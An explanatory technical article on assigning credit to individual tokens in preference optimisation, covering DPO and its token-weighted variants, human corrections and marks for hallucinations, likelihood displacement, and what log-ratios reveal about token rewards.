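# Token-level credit in preference optimisation without token-level human annotation

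## Why divide one preference between two answers among their tokens?

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The comparison normally covers whole answers, so a three-hundred-word reply may lose because of one wrong date, but the training data will contain only the two texts and which one was preferred. Token-level credit assignment means trying to work out how much each piece of an answer contributed to that choice, and training the model accordingly.

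Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

### From a choice to a training loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard way to get one, which is to sample two responses from a model and ask human labellers which they prefer. In much of the research on token weights, people don't make this comparison. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) sample five responses per prompt and rank them with a reward model, a separately trained model that scores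 answers. They use the highest-ranked response as the chosen one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

To learn from such choices, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

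Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the chosen response and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88.

The older training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the language model to earn high rewards from it. A penalty keeps the model being trained (the policy) close to a fixed starting model (the reference model). The penalty is a number, beta, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales. Solved for the reward, it reads

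$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and both responses answer the same prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from the policy and the reference model, with no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For one preference pair, written out by tokens, it is

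$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\Big(\sum_{t}\rho_t^{+}-\sum_{t}\rho_t^{-}\Big),\qquad \rho_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here *h* is the prompt and every token before the current one, and ρ is the token's log-ratio between the policy π_θ, which has trainable parameters θ, and the reference model. ρ is 0 where the two give the token the same probability, about 0.7 where the policy has doubled it, and negative where the policy has lowered it. The margin *m* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Beta multiplies every log-ratio, and smaller values let the policy move further from the reference model.

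DPO made preference training much easier to reproduce. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that many groups were struggling to build open versions of the older pipeline when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that people didn't find data and settings that worked until about that autumn. DPO is still used, for example in training OLMo 3, a family of fully open models released in 2025.

### What happens to the correct parts of a rejected answer

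The gradient of the loss, which determines the direction of each training step, shows how DPO spreads one verdict over many tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{+}\mid h_t^{+})-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{-}\mid h_t^{-})\Big)$$

The factor in front of the brackets is the same for every token in the pair. It is large when the policy ranks the two responses wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. Inside the brackets, every chosen token has a coefficient of +1 and every rejected token has a coefficient of −1. Training therefore pushes the probability of each chosen token up and each rejected token down with equal weight, regardless of how much the token contributed to the preference.

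Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is "Its capital is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney". Count each word as one token, let beta be 0.1, and use invented log-ratios of 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.7 for the chosen response and 0.1, 0, 0.1 and −0.8 for the rejected one. The sums are 1.0 and −0.6, so the margin is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 and the preference probability σ(0.16) is about 0.54. The push on a token is the rate at which the loss falls as that token's log-probability rises. It is 0.1 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.046 for each chosen token and −0.046 for each rejected token, so "The", "capital" and "is" are penalised as much as "Sydney", the only wrong word.

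Real rejected responses also mix correct and incorrect tokens. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that asks for every drug combination in a sentence from a cancer study. The rejected response copies the names bortezomib, cisplatin and pemetrexed correctly and puts them in the right structure. It fails because it mislabels that combination, invents a second one out of a gene and a laboratory technique, and adds formatting that the prompt forbade. DPO penalises the correctly copied names along with the errors. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *TIS-DPO* that DPO also encourages weak tokens in chosen responses as much as good ones.

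Shared openings are an exception. *TAB-PO* (2026), a study of structured outputs in which the two responses barely differ, shows that identical tokens after identical text contribute equal and opposite gradients, which cancel. If both answers had begun "The capital is", only the last word would have produced any net update. In the example the first words differ, so "capital" follows "Its" in one response and "The" in the other, and the gradients cancel only approximately. The complaint about correct tokens therefore applies mainly to tokens after the first difference, which make up nearly all of two freely written answers.

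The push on a token also differs from the resulting change in its probability, because all tokens share the model's parameters and an update aimed at one affects others. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which two responses differ by one token in the middle. After one DPO step, the tokens before the difference keep their probabilities, but the chosen and rejected responses are both likely to become less probable overall. This can happen because the loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses widens, even if both become less probable.

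In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. This result only partly supports finer credit, though it is often cited as a reason for it, because the same displacement occurred with single-token responses, where there is no credit to divide. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", for example, could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Their remedy was to filter out pairs whose two responses the model represents too similarly, without changing the loss.

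### Weighting the tokens

The obvious change is to multiply each log-ratio by a number of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_w=-\log\sigma(m_w),\qquad m_w=\beta\Big(\sum_t w_t^{+}\rho_t^{+}-\sum_t w_t^{-}\rho_t^{-}\Big)$$

When every *w* equals 1, this is ordinary DPO. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, and Dutulescu and colleagues both derive the gradient, in which each token's term is multiplied by its weight as long as the weights stay fixed during the step.

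If the last token of each response in the example has a weight of 3 and the others stay at 1, the chosen sum becomes 0.3 + 2.1 = 2.4, the rejected sum 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, and the margin 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46. The preference probability rises to about 0.61 even though the policy has not changed, so probabilities and losses computed under different weights are not comparable. The pushes are now 0.039 on the tokens with weight 1 and 0.116 on "Canberra" and "Sydney", with the sign reversed for the rejected response.

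| Token | Log-ratio | Push, all weights 1 | Push, weight 3 on last token | Push, same weights rescaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its (chosen) | 0.2 | +0.046 | +0.039 | +0.028 |
| capital (chosen) | 0 | +0.046 | +0.039 | +0.028 |
| is (chosen) | 0.1 | +0.046 | +0.039 | +0.028 |
| Canberra (chosen) | 0.7 | +0.046 | +0.116 | +0.085 |
| The (rejected) | 0.1 | −0.046 | −0.039 | −0.028 |
| capital (rejected) | 0 | −0.046 | −0.039 | −0.028 |
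| is (rejected) | 0.1 | −0.046 | −0.039 | −0.028 |
| Sydney (rejected) | −0.8 | −0.046 | −0.116 | −0.085 |

The last column matters because weights can change the overall strength of training as well as how credit is divided among tokens. Multiplying every weight by the same factor is identical to changing beta, so a scheme whose weights average 1.5, as here, also changes that strength. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the weights of each response to average 1. Dutulescu and colleagues instead keep chosen tokens at 1 and give rejected tokens weights between 0 and 1, which lowers the total penalty. As a side effect, shared openings no longer cancel, since the upward push on their tokens now exceeds the downward one.

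With weighting, DPO's derivation is no longer exact. The constant *Z*(*x*) cancelled because it depended only on the prompt, which both responses share. If each token has its own penalty strength, each position has its own constant, which depends on the text so far, so the constants generally don't cancel after the responses diverge. Zhao and colleagues accept the leftover term as an approximation, and Dutulescu and colleagues describe their weighted loss as a surrogate for the original objective. Huang and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square root of the largest departure of any weight from 1. Mild weights therefore keep the problem close to one with a known solution, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much for extreme weights.

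These groups even disagree about what a large weight means. Huang and colleagues read it as a stricter KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to the reference model on the tokens that matter most, while Zhao and colleagues read it as a looser penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference on those tokens. The algebra supports Huang and colleagues' reading. In the solution that Zhao and colleagues derive, a token's reward is its log-ratio times the local penalty strength. They define the weight as beta divided by that strength, so the log-ratio should be divided by the weight, but their loss multiplies the two.

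The looser reading is partly right about the start of training, when a token with three times the weight gets three times the gradient. But a heavier token also needs a smaller change in probability to add the same amount to the margin. With beta at 0.1, a token of weight 1 adds 0.3 once the policy makes it about twenty times as probable as the reference model did, while a token of weight 3 adds 0.3 when it is less than three times as probable.

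### Credit, weight and where they come from

Token credit is an estimate of how much of a response's quality or fault belongs to one token. Token weight is the multiplier chosen for that token in training. The literature does not keep the two terms apart; Zhao and colleagues, for example, use "token credit" for the multiplier. A weighting rule can use accurate credit estimates badly, and it can also improve training even when the estimates are rough.

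Liu and colleagues convert a token's credit into a training weight. They estimate the token's reward, cap the estimate at both ends, multiply it by a positive number for chosen responses or a negative number for rejected ones, and take the exponential of the result. With multipliers of 1 and −1 and no further scaling, a token with an estimated reward of 1 gets a weight of about 2.7 in a chosen response and about 0.37 in a rejected one. The weights differ even though the credit is the same, because training should reinforce a good token in a chosen response and penalise it less in a rejected one.

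Huang and colleagues note that their loss assumes nothing about where the weights come from, and proposals differ mainly in the source they use. People can supply the weights by marking an answer or by rewriting only its faulty parts, which is called segment-level correction. The weights can also come from two contrastive models, one inclined towards good responses and one towards bad, through the difference in the probabilities they give to the same token. Other proposals use the policy or its starting copy, taking the weights from its log-ratios, its attention (the numbers that set how much each token draws on earlier ones) or its gradients. Beta times the log-ratio already has the form of a reward for each token, so the log-ratios seem the easiest source to use, but many different sets of token rewards fit the same choice between whole answers.

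All of these methods still need a label for which whole response is better. Liu and colleagues need it to choose the sign of the exponent. Dutulescu and colleagues score each rejected token by comparing its gradient with the gradients of chosen responses, which requires knowing which responses were chosen and which were rejected. Huang and colleagues hide the label while they extract attention from a model judging the two answers, but their loss then uses the label to decide which response to make more likely. A person who rewrites the faulty words of an answer also provides the label, because the rewritten version serves as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

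## What do people supply when they correct or mark parts of an answer?

A person who rewrites the faulty part of an answer shows where it went wrong and supplies the words that belong there. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected corrections like this for a model that describes images and answers questions about them. Such models often hallucinate, for instance by mentioning a chair that isn't in the photograph or counting three dogs where there are two.

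Yu and colleagues give two reasons for not simply ranking whole answers. Long descriptions tend to have different merits and mistakes, so annotators often disagree about which is better. The preferred answer may also be wrong. For example, if both answers misread a clock, ranking them doesn't give the model the correct time.

They split the difference *Y* between a chosen and a rejected response into three parts:

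$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

*Y*ₚ is the behaviour people prefer, such as naming only objects that are in the picture. *Y*ₛ is shallow bias, features that accompany the preferred answers in the data but had nothing to do with the preference, such as frequent use of a particular word. *Y*ₙ is linguistic noise, the many ways of wording the same content. The equation describes the problem, but nobody measures these quantities. A model that learns *Y*ₛ has learned the wrong thing, and *Y*ₙ makes the preferred behaviour slower to learn because the model needs more examples to average out the noise.

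Two separately written answers differ in all three respects. If an annotator only changes "three dogs" to "two dogs", nearly all of the difference is *Y*ₚ. Yu and colleagues slightly overstate this when they say that corrections exclude the other two parts. If annotators fix most errors by deleting them, the chosen responses will tend to be shorter, and the model could learn brevity along with accuracy.

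The dataset has only about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction dataset and some written by GPT-4. The responses come from Muffin, the 13-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues went on to train. Corrected responses average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%, with the rest divided among attributes, actions and other errors.

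### Five times the weight on corrected words

Ordinary DPO scores a response by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities. Yu and colleagues replace this sum, for both the policy and the reference model, with a weighted average that they call dense DPO:

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)\Big),\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

*U* is the set of unchanged tokens, *C* is the set of tokens in corrected segments, and γ is the extra weight, set to 5. In the rejected response, *C* contains the faulty tokens that the annotator replaced.

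If 8 of a response's 80 tokens are corrected, equal weights make the corrected tokens 10% of the score. With γ at 5, *N* is 72 + 5 × 8 = 112, and their share rises to 40/112, or about 36%. Every token within a corrected segment gets the same weight, so if an annotator replaces a five-word phrase in which only the number was wrong, all five words count as corrected.

Dividing by *N* stops longer responses from accumulating larger scores, but it also changes the strength of training. Yu and colleagues set beta to 0.5, which would be the coefficient on each token's log-ratio without the division. In this example, the division reduces it to about 0.022 for corrected tokens and 0.0045 for the others. The average coefficient is 80 times smaller, which has the same effect as dividing beta by 80. Their formula for ordinary DPO has no such division, and they don't say whether the plain-DPO run in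 their comparison included it. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of the weights with a large change in how far the policy can move from the reference model.

The rise from 10% to 36% also overstates how much the weights add to the focus of training. Shared openings cancel in DPO's gradient, so everything before the first correction already drops out, and the shared words after it cancel in part. Plain DPO on corrected pairs thus concentrates on the corrections and what follows them without any weights at all. (Dense DPO actually loses a little of the cancellation, because *N* differs between the two responses whenever the replacement is longer or shorter than the error.)

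### How much came from the corrections and how much from the weights

Yu and colleagues tested their model on MHumanEval, a set of 146 image questions and description tasks for which people marked the hallucinations in each response. Besides training on preferences, they fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of human-labelled questions and short answers about images. The table gives the share of responses with at least one hallucination. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

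| Training | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Muffin) | 74.7% (109) | 33.6% (49) | 16.4% (24) | 26.0% (38) |
| VQA tuning only | 65.1% (95) | 34.3% (50) | 17.1% (25) | 17.1% (25) |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 57.5% (84) | 21.9% (32) | 11.6% (17) | 11.6% (17) |
| Corrections with dense DPO | 55.5% (81) | 21.9% (32) | 7.5% (11) | 14.4% (21) |

The full recipe reduced the number of responses with hallucinations by 28. VQA tuning accounts for 14 of these, the corrections with plain DPO for 11, and the weights for 3. A difference of 3 could easily be chance, since a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.25 even if the weighted model had fixed three responses and introduced hallucinations into none. With the weights, six fewer responses contained position errors and four more contained number errors.

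*RLHF-V* reports in its abstract that 1,400 corrections cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. That figure is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%; for hallucinations of any type, the relative fall is 25.7%. VQA tuning alone didn't reduce object errors, so the result is good evidence that the corrections help. Plain DPO reached the same 21.9% without token weights, so the result is no evidence that the weights help.

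The weights also do slightly better on a second benchmark, MMHal-Bench, at 52.1% against 54.2%. But the difference is only two responses out of 96, and MHumanEval takes 96 of its samples from MMHal-Bench, so this result hardly counts as independent support. The largest improvement came on Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions against lists of the objects in each photograph. The share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. Yu and colleagues didn't run the plain-DPO version on this benchmark, so it is unknown how much of that fall the weights produced.

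The model may have become less helpful on some tasks as it became more accurate. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, its conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its detailed description score fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and its complex reasoning score fell from 97.7 to 91.6. Yu and colleagues call its helpfulness comparable to the base model's.

*RLHF-V* also compares corrections with rankings. Yu and colleagues replaced their own data with 2,200 human preferences about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF, a project of the same year that ranked whole answers, and plotted the hallucination rate against the number of examples. The model did about as well with 200 corrections as with roughly ten times as many rankings. This is the paper's most direct evidence that models need fewer examples when feedback is localised, but the two datasets differ in more than the form of the feedback.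 The annotators had corrected answers from Muffin, the model being trained, so each correction addressed a mistake it had actually made. When Yu and colleagues used their data and method on another model, LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Some of the advantage may therefore come from correcting the mistakes of the same model that is being trained.

All of these models date from 2023. Later work has tried to do without human correctors. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), for example, uses models to detect and rewrite the errors. SENTINEL checks each sentence with object detectors, according to the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026).

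### Marking an error without fixing it

Annotators can also label part of an answer as wrong without correcting it. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had ten people label 16,000 image descriptions written by the model InstructBLIP, four for each of 4,000 photographs. The annotators divided each description into segments and labelled each segment accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. The analysis label was for subjective remarks, such as one about the charm of a street. Unmarked words counted as accurate.

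This gives no preference pairs, because each description stands alone. Gunjal and colleagues therefore apply a DPO-like loss to each segment separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}}=-\log\sigma(\beta k),\qquad k=\begin{cases}r&\text{if accurate}\\-r&\text{if inaccurate}\end{cases}\qquad r=\sum_{t\in\text{segment}}\rho_t$$

Here *r* is the sum of the segment's token log-ratios. Training raises the probability of accurate segments, lowers that of inaccurate ones and ignores the rest. DPO's rescaling constant *Z*(*x*) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when a segment is scored alone. The loss leaves it out, so it compares each segment's probability only with that segment's probability under the reference model.

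Each segment therefore has its own training strength, whereas DPO uses one factor for the whole pair. Gunjal and colleagues set beta to 0.5, so at the start, when the log-ratio *r* is 0, each token in a labelled segment gets a push of 0.25 up or down. Once an inaccurate segment's log-ratio has fallen to −4, the push on its tokens is only about 0.06, so training shifts towards errors that the model is still likely to make.

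People then checked descriptions of 50 new photographs. The share of factual content that was true rose from 71% for InstructBLIP to 83% after training, a 41% reduction in false content. The group also trained a reward model on the same labels and used it to pick the best of several descriptions. The best of 16 reached 82% and the best of 64 reached 87%, but this requires generating 16 or 64 descriptions for every one used. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic and possibly less precise.

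When they treated analysis segments as errors too, the share of true content was 70%, no better than before training. With more random sampling it was 58%, against 75% for the version that ignored analysis. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely also made the description less likely to end there, so the model kept writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe.

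Yu and colleagues object to marks for a similar reason, that marks discourage the wrong words without showing the right ones. If training lowers the probability of "three dogs", the model might equally move to "two dogs" or "four dogs". The objection is reasonable, but neither group tested it by training on both marks and corrections of the same answers, and the two groups' results come from different base models and tests.

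### Marking the kind of error

Marks can also record what is wrong with part of an answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that the supplied passages contradicted or didn't support; and missing information. The workers also wrote a corrected version of each answer. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, then used these models to train the language model with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF.

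The relevance reward model scores sub-sentences, the factuality model scores sentences, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The relevance model gives +1 to a sub-sentence it classifies as free of error and −1 to any other. Training assigns each reward to the last token of the piece scored, and PPO spreads it over earlier tokens using an estimate of how good the text is so far.

Wu and colleagues chose sub-sentences for relevance errors and sentences for factual errors because two people who marked the same 300 answers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. This suggests a limit to how finely people can assign credit by marking, since they can reliably identify a bad sentence but rely partly on taste to choose the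 exact tokens at fault.

On 200 test questions, human judges preferred the model trained this way on 30.5% and the one trained on ordinary rankings on 24.5%, with ties on 45%. That lead, 61 questions to 49, is not statistically convincing. The lead in completeness was clearer, at 19.5% to 9.5%. Wu and colleagues also report fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant passages than with rankings. But the new rewards are both more local and divided by type, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

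A simpler experiment in the same work isolates location better. The task was to continue a prompt without toxic language, and an existing toxicity detector supplied the rewards. One version scored the finished text. The other scored the text after every sentence and gave each sentence the change in toxicity since the previous one:

$$R_j=T(y_{1:j-1})-T(y_{1:j})$$

*T* is the detector's score. These rewards sum to the starting score minus the final score, because the terms in between cancel. The total therefore ranks finished texts exactly as the single reward does, and only the placement of the reward differs. The average worst toxicity among four samples was 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, against 0.192 for the untrained GPT-2. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text by an automatic measure. Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately and used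 different KL penalties, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but it is still good evidence that knowing where a fault lies helps even when the overall judgement stays the same.

### Why almost identical pairs can backfire

Correcting an answer produces a chosen and a rejected response that are nearly the same text, and on such pairs DPO can make both less likely. Marking parts of an answer avoids this problem. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues (2024) observed that accuracy can fall when the two responses are only a few edits apart. Their variant of DPO, Smaug, adds a term to the loss that keeps the chosen response likely.

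The words after a correction are one place where this can happen. Suppose both responses continue with the same word. DPO tries to raise its probability after the corrected text and lower it after the faulty text. But the model encodes the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and two nearly identical texts have nearly identical embeddings. Each push then affects both responses. In a toy model with only two possible next words, where training changes nothing but the output layer, the direction in which the word's probability moves in the chosen response is the sign of

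$$(1-p^{+})-s\,(1-p^{-})$$

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the word's probabilities after the corrected and the faulty text, and *s* measures how far the two embeddings overlap, with 1 for identical embeddings. If *p*⁺ is 0.9, *p*⁻ is 0.6 and *s* is 0.95, the result is 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, and the word becomes less likely even in the response that DPO is trying to encourage. With the two probabilities swapped, the result is 0.40 − 0.095 = +0.305, and the word becomes more likely. The danger is therefore greatest for words that the model already expects after the correct text and finds less natural after the error.

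The corrected word can also lose probability. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" as a one-word reply. The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, averaged over ten runs, while words such as "No" and "Never" gained. In their explanation, the model has a vector for each word in its vocabulary, and training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. In an invented example where the first coordinate stands for agreement, "Yes" is (3, 0), "Sure" is (2, 1) and "No" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Yes" from "Sure" cancels the agreement they share and leaves (−1, 1). Moving the embedding in this direction changes each word's score by the word's overlap with it: −3 for "Yes", −1 for "Sure" and +2 for "No". "Sure" gains on "Yes", which lowers the loss, but "No" gains on both.

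For longer responses, Razin and colleagues combine the overlaps between all positions into a single score, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\lVert H^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

*H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and the rejected response, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, they sorted two standard preference datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking and trained on each group separately. On the first dataset, UltraFeedback, training on groups with higher scores lowered the chosen response's probability more in every model, while training on pairs with low scores raised it.

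In ordinary preference data, sorting pairs by edit distance, as Pal and colleagues' account would suggest, predicted almost nothing. The CHES formula helps explain why. Two identical responses score exactly 0, but a pair can score well above 0 if the rejected response is much longer and its embeddings point in a similar direction. Such length differences are common in these datasets, and Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs. But the answers aren't minimal edits of each other, so the result doesn't show that corrected pairs avoid the problem Pal and colleagues describe.

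Smaug's extra term directly protects the chosen response's probability, as does an ordinary fine-tuning term that rewards the model for reproducing that response. In Razin and colleagues' experiment on refusing unsafe requests, adding the fine-tuning term prevented the fall in refusals, but discarding pairs of similar responses raised refusals further. They scored the pairs with a length-corrected version of CHES and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more.

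Such a filter is a poor match for human corrections. Once the score corrects for length, nearly identical responses still score close to 0, while most clearly different ones should score below 0, so the filter would tend to discard the pairs that annotators had worked to produce. A term that protects the chosen response fits corrected data better. Yu and colleagues used neither remedy. They report hallucination rates but not the probabilities of the corrected responses, so we don't know whether those probabilities fell. If they did, the fall was evidently mild enough for hallucinations to decrease anyway. Dense DPO's extra number errors amount to a difference of only four responses, which is too small to attribute to such a fall, even though "two" and "three" are as close as "Sure" and "Yes".

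## Can token credit be recovered from a choice between whole answers?

A choice between two complete answers gives information about their total rewards, but not directly about the rewards of individual tokens. Suppose a response has three tokens and its reward is the sum of their rewards. The total is 2 whether the token rewards are (2, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 2). In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives the response an 88% chance of being preferred to one with a total reward of 0, so no number of votes on this pair can show which token should get the credit.

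Even the gap between two answers' total rewards can be inferred only because people are inconsistent. A larger majority indicates a larger gap, but if everyone always picked the better answer, the choices would show only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some decision problems, noiseless preferences based on summed rewards never contain enough information to find the best policies.

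### Moving reward from one token to another

Potential-based reward shaping describes every way of moving reward around without affecting the choices. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each text so far, and changes each token's reward by the difference in potential that the token causes:

$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t)$$

Here *r*ₜ is the token's reward, *h*ₜ is the text before it and *h*ₜ₊₁ the text after it. Adding up the rewards cancels every potential except the first and last. If Φ is 0 for every finished response, each response to the prompt *x* loses the same amount, Φ(*x*), which drops out of the comparison as *Z*(*x*) did in DPO. In the example, a potential of 0 at the prompt, −2 after each of the first two tokens, and 0 at the end turns (2, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 2).

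Comparing more responses doesn't remove this freedom. Suppose two sets of token rewards give every possible response the same total. The difference between them, summed from the prompt to a given point in the text, is a potential, because a model that writes one token at a time can reach each text in only one way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a more general result, that comparisons of complete trajectories fix the reward only up to shaping and changes to steps that can never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that much the same ambiguity remains even when the learner infers rewards from an exactly known best policy, in a setting that favours varied behaviour.

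### What the log-ratio measures

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the positive result. It treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation, and shows that the log-ratio of an optimal policy measures how much a token changes the prospects of the whole answer.

One way to see this starts from DPO's formula for the best policy π*, which reweights the reference model's complete responses by exp(*r*/β). To get π*'s probability for a single token, add up all the complete responses that continue with it, and divide by the sum over all responses that share the text so far:

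$$\pi^{*}(y_t\mid h_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid h_{t+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid h_t\big]}$$

The averages run over the ways in which the reference model would finish the text. Taking logarithms and multiplying by beta gives

$$\beta\rho_t=F(h_{t+1})-F(h_t),\qquad F(h)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid h\big]$$

*F* is an average of the final rewards, weighted towards the best outcomes. The left-hand side is the implicit token reward, which is therefore the change in *F* when the model writes the token. Rafailov and colleagues write the same quantity as *r*ₜ + *V*\*(*h*ₜ₊₁) − *V*\*(*h*ₜ), where *V*\* includes only the reward still to come. This is a shaped reward with *V*\* as the potential. Token rewards that differ only by shaping give the same log-ratios, so the log-ratio selects one of them.

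The selected credit often falls on a word that looks harmless. Suppose the prompt asks for the heaviest land animal, the chosen response is "It is an elephant" and the rejected one is "It is a rhinoceros". After "It is", the reference model writes "an" half the time, always followed by "elephant", and "a" the other half, always followed by "rhinoceros". A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Once the model has written "a", the answer is certain to be wrong, so all the blame is assigned to "a" and none to "rhinoceros", although a reader would point to "rhinoceros" as the mistake.

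If the reference model recovers 20% of the time, by continuing "a" with "full-grown elephant", the blame is split in a way that depends on beta. The table gives the credit for each word under several rules. "It" and "is" receive no credit.

| Rule | an | elephant | a | rhinoceros | Chosen total minus rejected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, beta = 1 | +0.29 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.30 | 1 |
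| Log-ratio, beta = 0.1 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.84 | 1 |
| Change in the ordinary average reward | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 1 |
| All blame on the false word | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Every row implies that people prefer the elephant 73% of the time. With a small beta, *F* is close to the best outcome still possible, so "a" is penalised little while a correct answer remains possible, and the penalty falls mainly on "rhinoceros", which rules that answer out. With a large beta, *F* approaches the ordinary average. The implicit reward therefore depends on what the reference model tends to write and on beta, as well as on the text. An annotator who marks errors is doing a different task, and would probably produce the last row.

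### What a finite training run delivers

The formula describes a policy that has fully solved the training problem. It applies only if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the solution, and the comparisons cover enough responses to determine their totals. In the example, the credit for "a" depends on how good "a full-grown elephant" is, so it can't be right unless the training data also determine that. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any reward consistent with the choices, up to shaping, but how accurate the learned credit is depends on the training data.

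A typical dataset has two responses per prompt. After they diverge, each text so far usually occurs only once, and the pair supplies a single constraint on the sum of all the log-ratios. How one training step divides the change among the tokens then has little to do with which of them mattered. In a toy model where every position has its own adjustable scores for the next word, the step changes a token's log-probability in proportion to

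$$(1-p)^2+\sum_{v\neq y_t}p_v^2$$

where *p* is the token's current probability and *p*ᵥ that of each alternative. With one alternative, a token at 0.9 gets 0.02 and a token at 0.1 gets 1.62. The unexpected word thus receives 81 times the change, even if it is only an unusual synonym. What can correct this is repetition across prompts. An irrelevant word turns up in chosen and rejected responses alike, so the pushes on it tend to cancel, while the pushes on a word that regularly accompanies bad answers add up.

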